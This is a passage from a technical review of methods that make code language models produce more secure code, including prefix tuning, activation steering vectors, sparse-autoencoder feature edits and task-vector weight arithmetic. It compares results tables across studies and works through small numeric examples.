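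Temperature had opposite effects in the two studies. He and Vechev found higher security rates with the secure prefix at lower temperatures, while Lee and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped nearly everywhere, with or without training. On the largest model, the score with an ordinary prefix rose from 42% at temperature 0 to 86% at temperature 1. Differences in prompts and measures may account for some of the disagreement, but a prefix's security rate means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

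The evidence on newer models comes from Huang and colleagues, who retrained SVEN as a baseline for DeepGuard. Their test tasks follow He and Vechev's scenarios and include the unit tests that Fu and colleagues added.

| Model | Security rate, original model | Security rate, SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 69.8% | 77.9% |
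| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 76.5% | 82.3% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 76.3% | 85.9% |

The average gain is 5.2 points, compared with 33.2 for CodeGen-2.7B in the original experiment, and the joint rate improved clearly on only two of the five models. The newer models started from a higher security rate, but that explains only part of the difference. SVEN eliminated about 81% of the insecure share on CodeGen-2.7B, but only about 41% on Seed-Coder-8B, the newer model where it worked best. Since SVEN was being compared with the new method here, and its KL weight needs adjusting for each model, more careful tuning might have improved its results.

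Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier methods to their reliance on the model's last layer. In four of the five models, linear probes detected vulnerable code best in an earlier layer, and the signal had faded by the last one. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the signal was strongest in the last layer. If fading were the main obstacle, SVEN should have done relatively well on that model, but it was the only model whose security rate SVEN reduced.

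Seed-Coder-8B, from 2025, appears to be the newest model with a published SVEN result, so no one seems to have tested whether a trained prefix would still help a code model released in 2026.

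## How does adding a vector to a model's activations make its code safer?

A prefix has to be trained by gradient descent, whereas a steering vector can simply be the difference between the model's mean activations on secure and vulnerable code. Adding this vector can make the model's code safer only if its activations already differ between the two.

### Do activations separate secure from vulnerable code?

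Yu and colleagues asked models to judge whether code was vulnerable, and most did about as well as chance, even with worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recognised 74% of the secure programs but only 23% of the vulnerable ones, because it called most code secure. It recognised 1% of the programs with SQL injection. CodeLlama-7B erred in the other direction, recognising 64% of the vulnerable programs and 10% of the secure ones.

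For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the nine vulnerability classes in SVEN's dataset. They trained each probe on 50 to 150 programs, using only the activation at each program's last token. Half of the test programs were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Asking the model | Probe, code alone | Probe, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
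| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40% | 75% | 82% |

The 14B model scored below chance partly because many of its answers were unusable, but its activations were the easiest to classify. The examples in the prompt made the probes more accurate. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes, so these simple classifiers gained little from a nonlinear boundary.

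In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Maximilian Wendlinger and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security computed a security direction for Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with the activation of each token in two password-hashing functions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The three tokens with the highest similarity were in the secure function, and the three with the lowest were in the insecure one, which used the outdated hash function MD5. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often aware of a flaw as they write it. This pair of functions illustrates the effect but can't show how common it is.

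### Computing the vector and adding it

Suppose a model's activations held two numbers instead of thousands. The table gives invented activations for secure and vulnerable solutions to three tasks.

| Task | Secure | Vulnerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Shell command | (5, 6) | (3, 5) | (2, 1) |
| File path | (3, 8) | (2, 6) | (1, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |

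The activations depend on the task as well as on security. For example, both file path programs have a high second number. Subtracting the activations of one program in a pair from those of the other removes most of the task's effect, and averaging these differences across pairs gives the difference in means, v = (2, 1).

During generation, researchers change the activation at the chosen layer:

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{a} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

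Suppose the model is writing a database query and its activation is (1, 3). As in the SQL example at the start, the next token is either a question mark, which is the secure choice, or a quotation mark. The last step of a model computes a score for each token as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. To keep the arithmetic short, let the first number be the question mark's score and the second the quotation mark's. The probability of the secure choice is then

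$$P(\texttt{?}) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{3}} \approx 12\%$$

With α = 1, the activation becomes (3, 4) and the probability rises to 27%. It is 50% with α = 2 and 73% with α = 3. A negative α lowers the probability, to about 5% with α = −1. The vector raises both scores, but it raises the question mark's score by one point more for each unit of α, and only the gap between the scores affects the choice.

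At α = 3 the activation is (7, 6), which is farther along v than any program's activation in the table. Strong steering can therefore give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, which may explain why strongly steered models produce broken code.

In a real model, researchers often add the vector in a middle layer, and later layers transform it before it affects any token's score. If they also add it to the activations at the prompt's tokens, attention heads in the later layers carry the change forward to the code the model writes.

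### Choosing a layer

One way to choose a layer is to add the vector at each layer in turn and observe the output. Wendlinger and colleagues did this in the test mentioned earlier, where a model chooses between a secure and an insecure option. The effect was largest at layer 12 or 13 for most of their six models and at layer 15 for StarCoder2. Adding the vector to early or late layers hardly changed the answers.

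Another way to choose a layer is to pick the one where a probe is most accurate. Yu and colleagues chose the last attention block this way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yan and Yao found that probes worked best between layers 9 and 11 for path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection and unsafe deserialization, but at the final layer for certificate validation. Huang and colleagues found that the last layer was best in only one of five models.

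Other measures give different results. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) compares the size of activations in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. Activations for secure and vulnerable code differed in the early layers and at the end, but hardly at all in layers 4 to 23 when all vulnerability classes were combined. Out-of-bounds writes stood out most at layer 2. Double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, still showed a clear difference at layer 14, perhaps because detecting them requires keeping track of a variable.

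Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, used C code to compute difference-in-means vectors at several layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. From layer 3 to layer 23, the vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993. The vector at the last layer pointed in an unrelated direction.

These results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. A probe's accuracy indicates where information is easiest to extract, but changing the activations there may do little to the output. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that how well a direction separated correct from incorrect programs did not, on its own, predict whether an intervention would work. Measuring the intervention's effect is therefore a better way to choose a layer.

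Activation patching is another way to test this effect. A researcher runs the model on a prompt that leads to safe code, saves the activations at one layer, and inserts them while the model processes a prompt that leads to unsafe code. If safe tokens become more likely, that layer influences whether the code is safe. The LessWrong post *a steering vector for sql injection vulnerabilities in phi 1* applies this idea to eight pairs of SQL prompts, counting tokens such as `?` and `%s` as safe, and quotation marks and plus signs as unsafe.

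### Choosing a token position

Researchers also have to decide which tokens' activations to use. The last token's activation can reflect everything before it in the program, but that token may be a closing bracket that has little to do with the flaw. Averaging over all tokens includes the relevant ones along with many irrelevant ones. Melo and colleagues found that averaging worked considerably better than using the last token in their experiments.

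Wendlinger and colleagues avoid the problem with a multiple-choice question. They show the model both programs of a pair, labelled (A) and (B), and ask it to choose one. They append "(A)" to the prompt in one run and "(B)" in another, then subtract the activations for the insecure answer from those for the secure one. The text before the answer is the same in both runs, so the difference depends only on the answer. They label the secure program (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letter averages out.

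This concentrates the comparison in one place, but the researchers then take the vector from a model judging finished programs and use it on a model that is still writing one. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven types of prompt for building vectors, on language models in general. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. But the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Steering could similarly improve security on average while making the code less secure on some tasks.

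Researchers also choose at which tokens to add the vector. Wendlinger and colleagues add it at every token, including those in the prompt, while Yu and colleagues add a correction only when a probe classifies the model's current state as vulnerable.

### Choosing a strength

Wendlinger and colleagues varied α on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the results on CodeGuard+.

| α | pass@1 | Joint rate | Security rate |
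|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 73.1% | 45.5% | 62.7% |
| −2 | 76.3% | 47.6% | 62.7% |
| −1 | 76.4% | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| 0 | 75.2% | 49.3% | 65.2% |
| 1 | 78.8% | 52.9% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 67.4% |

The joint rate peaks at α = 1. Tuning α by the security rate alone would lead to a choice of 3, which produces fewer usable programs than no steering. Wendlinger and colleagues used 1 in their main experiments and did little tuning, so other models might do better with another value.

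In this experiment, α = 1 means adding the difference in means at its original length, which depends on the model, the layer and the pairs. Melo and colleagues instead scale their direction to a length of 1. In the two-number example, v has a length of √5, or about 2.24, so α = 1 with the original vector has the same effect as α = 2.24 with the scaled one. Yu and colleagues use a probe's weights for some of their vectors, and the length of those vectors depends on how they trained the probe.

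Even vectors of equal length can have different effects, since a shift that is large for one model's activations may be small for another's. The ratio of the shift's length to the activation's length would be more informative. In the example, α = 1 adds a vector 71% as long as the activation (1, 3).

### Mixture of corrections

Yu and colleagues use a separate vector for each vulnerability class. They call the method a mixture of corrections and tried four ways of computing the vectors:

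- The difference in means.
- The normal vector of a linear probe. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and this vector points straight across it to the secure side.
- A normal vector from a probe trained on compressed activations, which keep only the 50 to 100 directions in which the data vary most.
- A small neural network that computes a new correction from the current activation. Its training uses the lines that programmers changed in each security fix.

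As the model writes each token, the probes check its activation for all nine classes. The correction is

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{a} + \alpha(t)\sum_j g_j\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the vector for class j, and $g_j$ is 1 if that class's probe detects a risk and 0 if it doesn't. If the probes for SQL injection and cross-site scripting both detect a risk, the model receives the sum of the two vectors. A confident probe counts no more than one that barely crosses the boundary. (The published algorithm adds the vectors one at a time, and each probe examines the activation after the previous corrections, so the order of the classes could matter.)

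The multiplier α(t) shrinks exponentially with the number t of tokens written so far. Yu and colleagues introduced this decay because the corrections built up and made long outputs less meaningful. But the decay also means that a dangerous call late in a program gets little correction. If the multiplier halved every 50 tokens, for example, a call at token 200 would get one sixteenth of the original strength.

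The test used CodeQL to detect vulnerabilities in code written for SVEN's security scenarios, and HumanEval to measure correctness. Each cell below gives the security rate, then pass@1 on HumanEval, both in percent.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 / 70.2 | 76.8 / 79.9 | 87.8 / 78.9 |
| Difference in means | 84.7 / 73.9 | 84.0 / 81.4 | 88.5 / 80.2 |
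| Normal vector | 83.3 / 74.5 | 84.3 / 82.0 | 87.5 / 78.9 |
| Normal vector, compressed | 85.0 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 82.0 | 88.3 / 78.3 |
| Neural network | 84.9 / 70.8 | 85.7 / 81.2 | 88.0 / 82.0 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in correctness for the 7B model, but these come from two different versions of the method, the neural network and the normal vector. The other two models' security rates rose by at most 1.2 points. Training the neural network worked only slightly better than taking a simple difference in means.

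Yu and colleagues also retrained SVEN on these models. It reduced the 7B model's security rate to 65.0% and the 14B model's to 69.7%, and its training failed on the 3B model. Huang and colleagues found a much smaller drop on the 7B model. Steering vectors may suit these newer models better than a trained prefix, but in both studies SVEN was only a baseline.

Correctness usually improved slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable, so steering away from one may reduce the other. As in SVEN's own evaluation, correctness and security were measured on different tasks, so the scores don't show how often the same code is both correct and secure.

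The probes and the decay mattered mainly for correctness. With both, the 7B model had a security rate of 84.3% and a HumanEval score of 82.0%. Adding the normal vectors without using the probes gave 81.7% and 77.0%. Removing only the decay raised the security rate to 85.8% but lowered the HumanEval score to 69.6%.

One formula for converting the compressed vector back to full size also added the average activation of the whole dataset. This pushed the model far from its normal state, reducing its HumanEval score from 79.9% to 19.8% and its security rate to 6.3%.

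Subtracting the corrections should make the code less secure, but on the 7B model, subtracting the difference in means lowered the security rate by only 1.3 points, and subtracting the normal vectors raised it from 76.8% to 80.4%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the nine vectors partly cancelled each other out because the test subtracted them all at once. The result could also mean that disturbing the activations in any direction changes the security rate, in which case some of the gain from steering would have little to do with security.

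They also added normal vectors from the Qwen2.5-Coder models to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size. Security improved by 2.7 points at 3B and 0.3 at 7B, but fell by 5.4 at 14B. The vectors seem to depend on the model that produced them, even within one family.

### SCS-Code

In Secure Concept Steering for CodeLLMs (SCS-Code), Wendlinger and colleagues add one vector at one layer, whatever the task, and use no probes. They compute the vector from pairs of secure and vulnerable snippets in CyberNative, a synthetic dataset with more than 400 pairs for each language they studied. With about 50 Python pairs, the vector was around 99% similar to the one from the full set, so they used 50.

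In Llama-3.1-8B, the security vector's cosine similarity with a vector for functional correctness was 0.02, about what two random directions would give. Models trained specifically on code had higher values, up to 0.44 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, so moving such a model toward security would also move it somewhat toward correctness. The vector also depended somewhat on the choice of dataset. Python vectors from three datasets had similarities of 0.58 to 0.75 with each other at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and above 0.9 in StarCoder2.

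Wendlinger and colleagues also looked for subconcepts, which are separate representations of different kinds of flaw. They used only vulnerable programs, in four groups: insecure use of `eval`, unsafe deserialization, memory errors and missing input validation. They reduced each activation to two numbers and trained a linear classifier to identify the group. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.41 at the first layer to 0.72 at layer 14. In the text, they place the subconcepts around layers 20 to 25, but the classifier's scores there are below 0.5.

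A probe can tell types of vulnerability apart without recognising that any of the code is vulnerable, because programs that call `eval` look different from programs that manage memory, whether or not they are secure. Melo and colleagues found that probes distinguished between two types of vulnerability much better than between vulnerable and secure code.

Wendlinger and colleagues tested steering on CodeGuard+ with six models at a temperature of 0.4. They counted a program as insecure if either CodeQL or SonarQube flagged it.

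| Model | pass@1, unsteered | pass@1, steered | Joint rate, vector subtracted | Joint rate, unsteered | Joint rate, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 53.1% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 80.3% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
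| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0% | 72.9% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Adding the vector raised the joint rate in every model, by 4.0 points on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain came mostly from more programs working, since the share of working programs that were secure rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%. On DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, that share rose from 60.0% to 65.0%, which is better evidence of an effect on security. Subtracting the vector reduced the joint rate in four models and raised it slightly in Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B.

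As a control, five random vectors with the same length as the steering vector gave Llama-3.1-8B an average joint rate of 49.0%. This is about the same as no steering, so the vector's direction matters. The control would have been more informative on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, where steering had a larger effect on security.

Steering did not fix some classes of vulnerability. With steering, Llama-3.1-8B wrote working code for most log injection tasks, but none of it passed the analyzers' security checks. The same was true for code injection.

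The comparison with earlier methods also used CodeGuard+, and the table gives joint rates. SafeCoder is the fine-tuning method described above. Constrained decoding lets developers specify keywords that the output must or must not contain. The last method is a comment that emphasises security.

| Model | Earlier method | Earlier method alone | SCS-Code alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Constrained decoding | 59.2% | 52.9% | 61.6% |
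| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Constrained decoding | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 25.5% | 48.2% | 28.3% |
| Mistral-7B | SafeCoder | 49.0% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Comment | 46.2% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | Comment | 13.7% | 46.4% | 15.6% |

The paper's comparison lists a joint rate of 42.2% for SCS-Code on Mistral-7B. All four scores in that row are identical to those of the unsteered CodeLlama-7B, which suggests a copying error, so the table above uses the result from the steering experiment.

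Constrained decoding alone did better than SCS-Code on both models, but it requires knowing in advance which calls are safe for a task. SCS-Code easily beat the comment, which often led the models to write only more comments. It also beat SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B, where SafeCoder's fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to write working code. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model did little to restore that ability.

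On CWEval, four models wrote code that was both working and secure 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more often with SCS-Code. SCS-Code did slightly better than constrained decoding, but even the best steered model succeeded in only about 20% of attempts.

### Surgical Repair

The methods above compute their vectors from finished programs, but vectors can also be computed from instructions. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) describes Surgical Repair, which Sandoval developed with Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. This method uses a separate vector for each type of vulnerability. According to *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), a later study of steering for cryptographic code, these vectors come from paired instructions for secure and insecure implementations. For example, one instruction might ask for a database lookup with a parameterised query, and the other for the same lookup with string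 concatenation.

The instructions differ before the model has written any code, so the vector can capture the state in which the model is about to write a secure program. This is closer to how researchers later use the vector. But the vector may also capture the wording of the instructions. In the LessWrong post on SQL injection, for example, the vulnerable prompts have function names ending in "insecure" and ask the model to complete "the insecure function". Yan and Yao avoided this problem by using only their same-prompt pairs.

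Sandoval attributes insecure code to a conflict in the model's final layer. In his account, the model detects a risky pattern in its early layers, but this signal has no effect through the middle layers, and in the final layer the pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted output outweighs it. He calls this the format-reliability gap. The steering vector is meant to strengthen the security signal in the final layer.

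Sandoval reports that this reduced insecure generation by up to 74%, with almost no added overhead and no loss of general code quality. If that is a relative reduction, as the wording suggests, a vulnerability rate of 50% would fall to 13%, and a rate of 10% would fall to 2.6%.

The single-layer explanation is hard to reconcile with SCS-Code, where adding a vector in the middle layers changed the models' answers but adding it in late layers had little effect. Both findings could be true if an artificially enlarged signal has effects that the natural one lacks, or if the models differ. Sandoval lists two open questions: whether the explanation holds for other architectures and sizes, and whether vectors for several vulnerabilities interfere with each other when a task involves more than one.

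### Does the model know that its code is insecure?

Sandoval argues that lack of knowledge isn't why models write insecure code, because a model that writes a vulnerability will often identify and explain it when asked. *Broken by Default*, a 2026 study, supports this argument. Its five models detected 70 of 89 flaws when they reviewed vulnerable code they had written, with rates ranging from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. Asking for secure code in the original prompt reduced vulnerabilities by only 4 percentage points on average.

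But the models that Yu and colleagues questioned did no better than chance. They were mostly smaller, and they had to judge functions from real projects, where the flaw may depend on code outside the function. The two tests also measure different things. A model that calls every program vulnerable would detect all 89 flaws, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate on secure code. CodeLlama-7B recognised 64% of the vulnerable programs, which would make it look fairly knowledgeable if one ignored its results on secure code.

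The signal in the activations is also imperfect. Melo and colleagues studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using pairs of C functions from before and after security fixes. They computed a direction from some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The vulnerable version lay further toward the vulnerable end of that direction than the fixed version in 87 to 88% of the test pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

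They then trained probes to classify single programs without the counterpart. The best result was an AUROC of about 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable program as riskier than a randomly chosen secure one, and 0.5 is chance. A small neural network did no better.

The invented activations above show how both results can be true. A program's position along v = (2, 1) is twice its first number plus its second. The secure programs have positions 9, 16 and 14, and their vulnerable counterparts have positions 3, 11 and 10. The secure program has the higher position in every pair. But the secure database query, at 9, is below two of the vulnerable programs, so no single cut-off separates the groups.

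This is not a serious problem for SCS-Code, because adding a vector requires only a direction, not a classification of the current program. The mixture of corrections does require a classification, because it uses a probe to determine whether to intervene. Its probes were more accurate than those of Melo and colleagues, possibly because each covered a single class and had examples in the prompt. The way the researchers divided the data may also have raised the probes' accuracy. If one version of a function is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe is not being tested on unfamiliar code. Melo and colleagues kept such pairs together and found that this choice affects the score.

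The researchers also checked whether the direction only reflected length, since the vulnerable functions in their main dataset were 20% longer on average. The probe scores stayed almost the same after they removed the effect of length. They could not rule out that the direction reflects code changes in general, because every pair consists of an older and a newer version. Testing this would require pairs from ordinary refactoring, in which programmers reorganise code without fixing a flaw, but such data are scarce for C.

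A readable signal therefore shows that the activations contain information correlated with security. The model may still not represent the code as dangerous, since a probe could be detecting `md5` simply because it tends to appear in vulnerable programs. The password example also has the timing problem noted earlier for probes, because the model has already received the insecure tokens. To support the claim that the information was present before the model chose the insecure code, researchers would have to find the signal at the token before that choice.

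Steering provides further evidence that a direction can affect what the model writes, but a vector may make code safer without representing a concept of security. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) used difference-in-means vectors to change which programming language or library three code models chose. The vectors often worked even when the prompt specified the opposite choice. A security vector could likewise work by making the model more likely to choose a safer library. Developers would still get safer code on similar tasks, but the vector might not prevent flaws that changing the library can't fix.

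## Can vulnerable patterns be reduced by editing individual features or weights?

A steering vector shifts a model's whole activation, so it can carry along anything else that differed between the secure and vulnerable programs. Some researchers try to be more selective by suppressing only the parts of an activation that accompany vulnerable code. Others change the model's weights instead. (Yan and Yao narrow the intervention differently, by adding vectors at selected attention heads.)

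### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A pattern such as "this string is an SQL command" usually involves many of the numbers, and each number contributes to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is another network, trained to separate these patterns. It has an encoder, which rewrites the activation as a longer list of feature scores, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

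*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) sets out the steps for one common type:

1. The encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a list of scores, one per feature. There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation.
2. The autoencoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score $c_i$ by that feature's direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ and adds up the results, which gives $\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i c_i\mathbf{f}_i$.

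Training brings the rebuilt activation close to the original. Some versions have no fixed k and use a penalty to keep most scores at zero. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + w\,S(\mathbf{c})$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, $S(\mathbf{c})$ penalises lists that are not sparse, and w sets the balance between them.

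Suppose an activation is (3.1, 1.8) and the autoencoder keeps two features. One, with direction (1, 0) and score 3, is active when a program joins user text to a string. The other, with direction (0, 1) and score 2, is active in database commands. The rebuilt activation is (3, 2). To suppress the first feature, researchers subtract its contribution:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - c_j\mathbf{f}_j = (3.1, 1.8) - 3\cdot(1, 0) = (0.1, 1.8)$$

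The edit leaves the database part unchanged. In a sorting function, the first feature would score zero and the edit would change nothing, whereas a fixed steering vector shifts the activation regardless of the task. Researchers could also replace the original activation with the one the autoencoder rebuilds without the feature, here (0, 2), but this discards everything the autoencoder failed to capture, including details that working code may need.

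This training doesn't involve security, so researchers have to find the relevant features afterwards, for example by comparing scores on secure and vulnerable programs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* reports an F1 score of up to 0.89 for detecting buggy functions with features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. As with linear probes, though, detection alone doesn't show that a feature affects what the model writes.

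### THEA

In *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*, El Husseini, Izza and colleagues (2026) describe THEA, a tool that acts on internal representations linked to vulnerable code. They first examine the knowledge stored in a model and separate out the representations that contribute to vulnerabilities. A sparse autoencoder is one way to separate them. During generation, THEA detects when the model is about to use one of these representations, then intercepts and modifies that access.

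THEA reportedly improved Llama 3.1's results on CyberSecEval, Meta's set of security tests, by around 15% overall across 30 vulnerability types. Buffer overflows of type CWE-120, in which a program copies data without checking that it fits, fell by 43%, and SQL injection fell by 30%. CWE-338, the use of a predictable random number generator where security requires an unpredictable one, fell by only 11%. If these reductions are relative, a 40% vulnerability rate would fall to about 23% for buffer overflows, 28% for SQL injection and 36% for CWE-338.

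El Husseini and colleagues report that the same internal signals reliably indicate when a vulnerability occurs, so even where the repair is weak, a tool could warn the developer about code it failed to fix.

They also report that the interventions don't degrade the model's performance or introduce new security risks. If they measured performance on ordinary programming problems, the results don't show how often the model's code is both correct and secure, and SVEN's HumanEval scores had the same limitation.

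El Husseini and colleagues conclude that models explicitly learn vulnerability patterns and actively use them. *Dissecting the Black Box* suggests that Gemma-2-2b instead detects flaws mainly through attention heads that recognise safe patterns. If generation works the same way, a model might write vulnerable code because a safe pattern is too weak, and suppressing a vulnerable pattern would not address the cause. But detecting a flaw and writing code are different tasks, and the two studies used different models, so both accounts could be right.

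### Do sparse autoencoders steer better than simple methods?

Sparse autoencoders are networks that split a model's activations into readable features. On *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering language models in general, even simple baselines outperform them, so readable features are not necessarily useful for steering.

However, the benchmark's aims differ from those of secure code generation. One of its response-generation templates calls for text that relates to a given concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". An incoherent program would probably not run. A method's ability to add a concept to text is therefore weak evidence that it can replace an unsafe call and leave the rest of a program intact.

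The benchmark's result may also depend on how researchers choose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label features. Their sparse autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. They also found that keeping very few features active may not be crucial for steering. For security, contrastive pairs could supply the labels this selection needs.

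These findings don't show whether THEA is better than a plain steering vector. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two on the same model and tasks, with functional tests.

### Task vectors

The second approach changes the model's weights. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and its original weights. Researchers can scale this vector and add it to the original weights to strengthen the behaviour learned in fine-tuning, or subtract it to suppress that behaviour. A task vector resembles a steering vector but consists of changes to weights, so it affects how the model computes every activation.

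In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Felix Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo introduce SecVecCoder. They fine-tune one copy of a model toward secure code and another toward vulnerable code, using SVEN's 803 pairs. They then subtract the original weights, $W_{\text{base}}$, from each copy's weights to get a secure task vector, $\tau_{\text{sec}}$, and an insecure one, $\tau_{\text{insec}}$.

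The final model adds the secure vector and subtracts the insecure one, multiplied by the scaling factor θ:

$$W_{\text{steered}} = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - \theta\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

If a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the vulnerable copy, then with θ = 1.5 its new value is 0.50 + 0.03 − 1.5 × (−0.02) = 0.56, which is farther from the vulnerable copy's value than the secure copy's is. If both copies instead have the value 0.53, perhaps because both learned the same coding style, the new value is 0.50 + 0.03 − 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.485. The subtraction removes the shared change and pushes the weight below its original value. The method therefore depends on how well training separates security from everything else in the examples.

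### The three training objectives

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training the copies. Supervised fine-tuning makes every token of the secure or vulnerable examples more likely. SafeCoder-style training combines a loss for general programming, a loss that favours secure code, and the unlikelihood loss, which discourages vulnerable code. Localized Preference Optimization (LPO) concentrates on the tokens that differ within a pair.

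LPO gives each program a score, where $|c|$ is its length in tokens and $m_t$ is a mask like SVEN's that marks the differing tokens:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_t m_t\log P(c_t \mid \text{earlier tokens and the prompt})$$

For the secure copy, the main loss compares the score of the secure program $c^+$ with that of the vulnerable program $c^-$:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma), \qquad \Delta = \beta\,[s(c^+) - s(c^-)], \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

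The training loss uses β = 10 and γ = 5.4, where γ is the margin by which the secure program should outscore the vulnerable one. A small additional loss keeps the unchanged tokens likely. The vulnerable copy learns to prefer the vulnerable program instead.

For example, a secure program and a vulnerable one might each have 20 tokens and differ in four. If the model gives each differing token a probability of 37% in the secure program and 61% in the vulnerable one, the scores are −0.2 and −0.1, Δ is −1 and the loss is about 6.4. If training changes the probabilities to 78% and 4%, the scores become −0.05 and −0.65, Δ rises to 6 and the loss falls to about 0.44.

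The table shows how similar the secure and insecure task vectors were across six models. The last column gives the average improvement in the joint rate relative to the original model, using each model's best setting.

| Training objective | Cosine similarity of the two vectors | Weights changed in the same direction | Average relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.33 to 0.77 | 86 to 96% | 10.3% |
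| SafeCoder-style | 0.16 to 0.58 | 58 to 73% | 22.2% |
| LPO | −0.73 to 0.03 | 13 to 52% | 36.1% |

With supervised fine-tuning, learning secure code and learning vulnerable code changed most weights in the same direction. LPO separated the two far better and gave the largest improvement, which fits the single-weight example. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objectives, because SafeCoder-style training used a different and much larger dataset, and LPO started from the copies that supervised fine-tuning had produced.

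### The scaling factor

Besides the formula above, Wang and colleagues tried subtracting only the insecure vector and scaling both vectors equally. They tested seven values of θ for each formula. The best value depended on the model, and high values often lowered the joint rate because fewer programs worked. They chose to add the secure vector once and use θ = 1.5, which gave the highest average joint rate, 78.9%.

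The next table gives joint rates on 17 CodeGuard+ scenarios from the classes in the training data. The researchers sampled 100 completions per scenario at temperature 0.1. "Secure vector only" is the same as ordinary fine-tuning with LPO.

| Model | Original | Secure vector only | Insecure vector subtracted only | SecVecCoder | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 70.1% | 77.4% | 90.4% | 80.5% (DeepGuard) |
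| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 80.2% | 77.9% | 96.0% | 75.3% (SafeCoder) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 73.4% | 69.6% (DeepGuard) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 64.0% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 79.3% (SafeCoder) |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 74.8% | 69.4% (SVEN) |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 64.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% | 68.0% (SafeCoder) |

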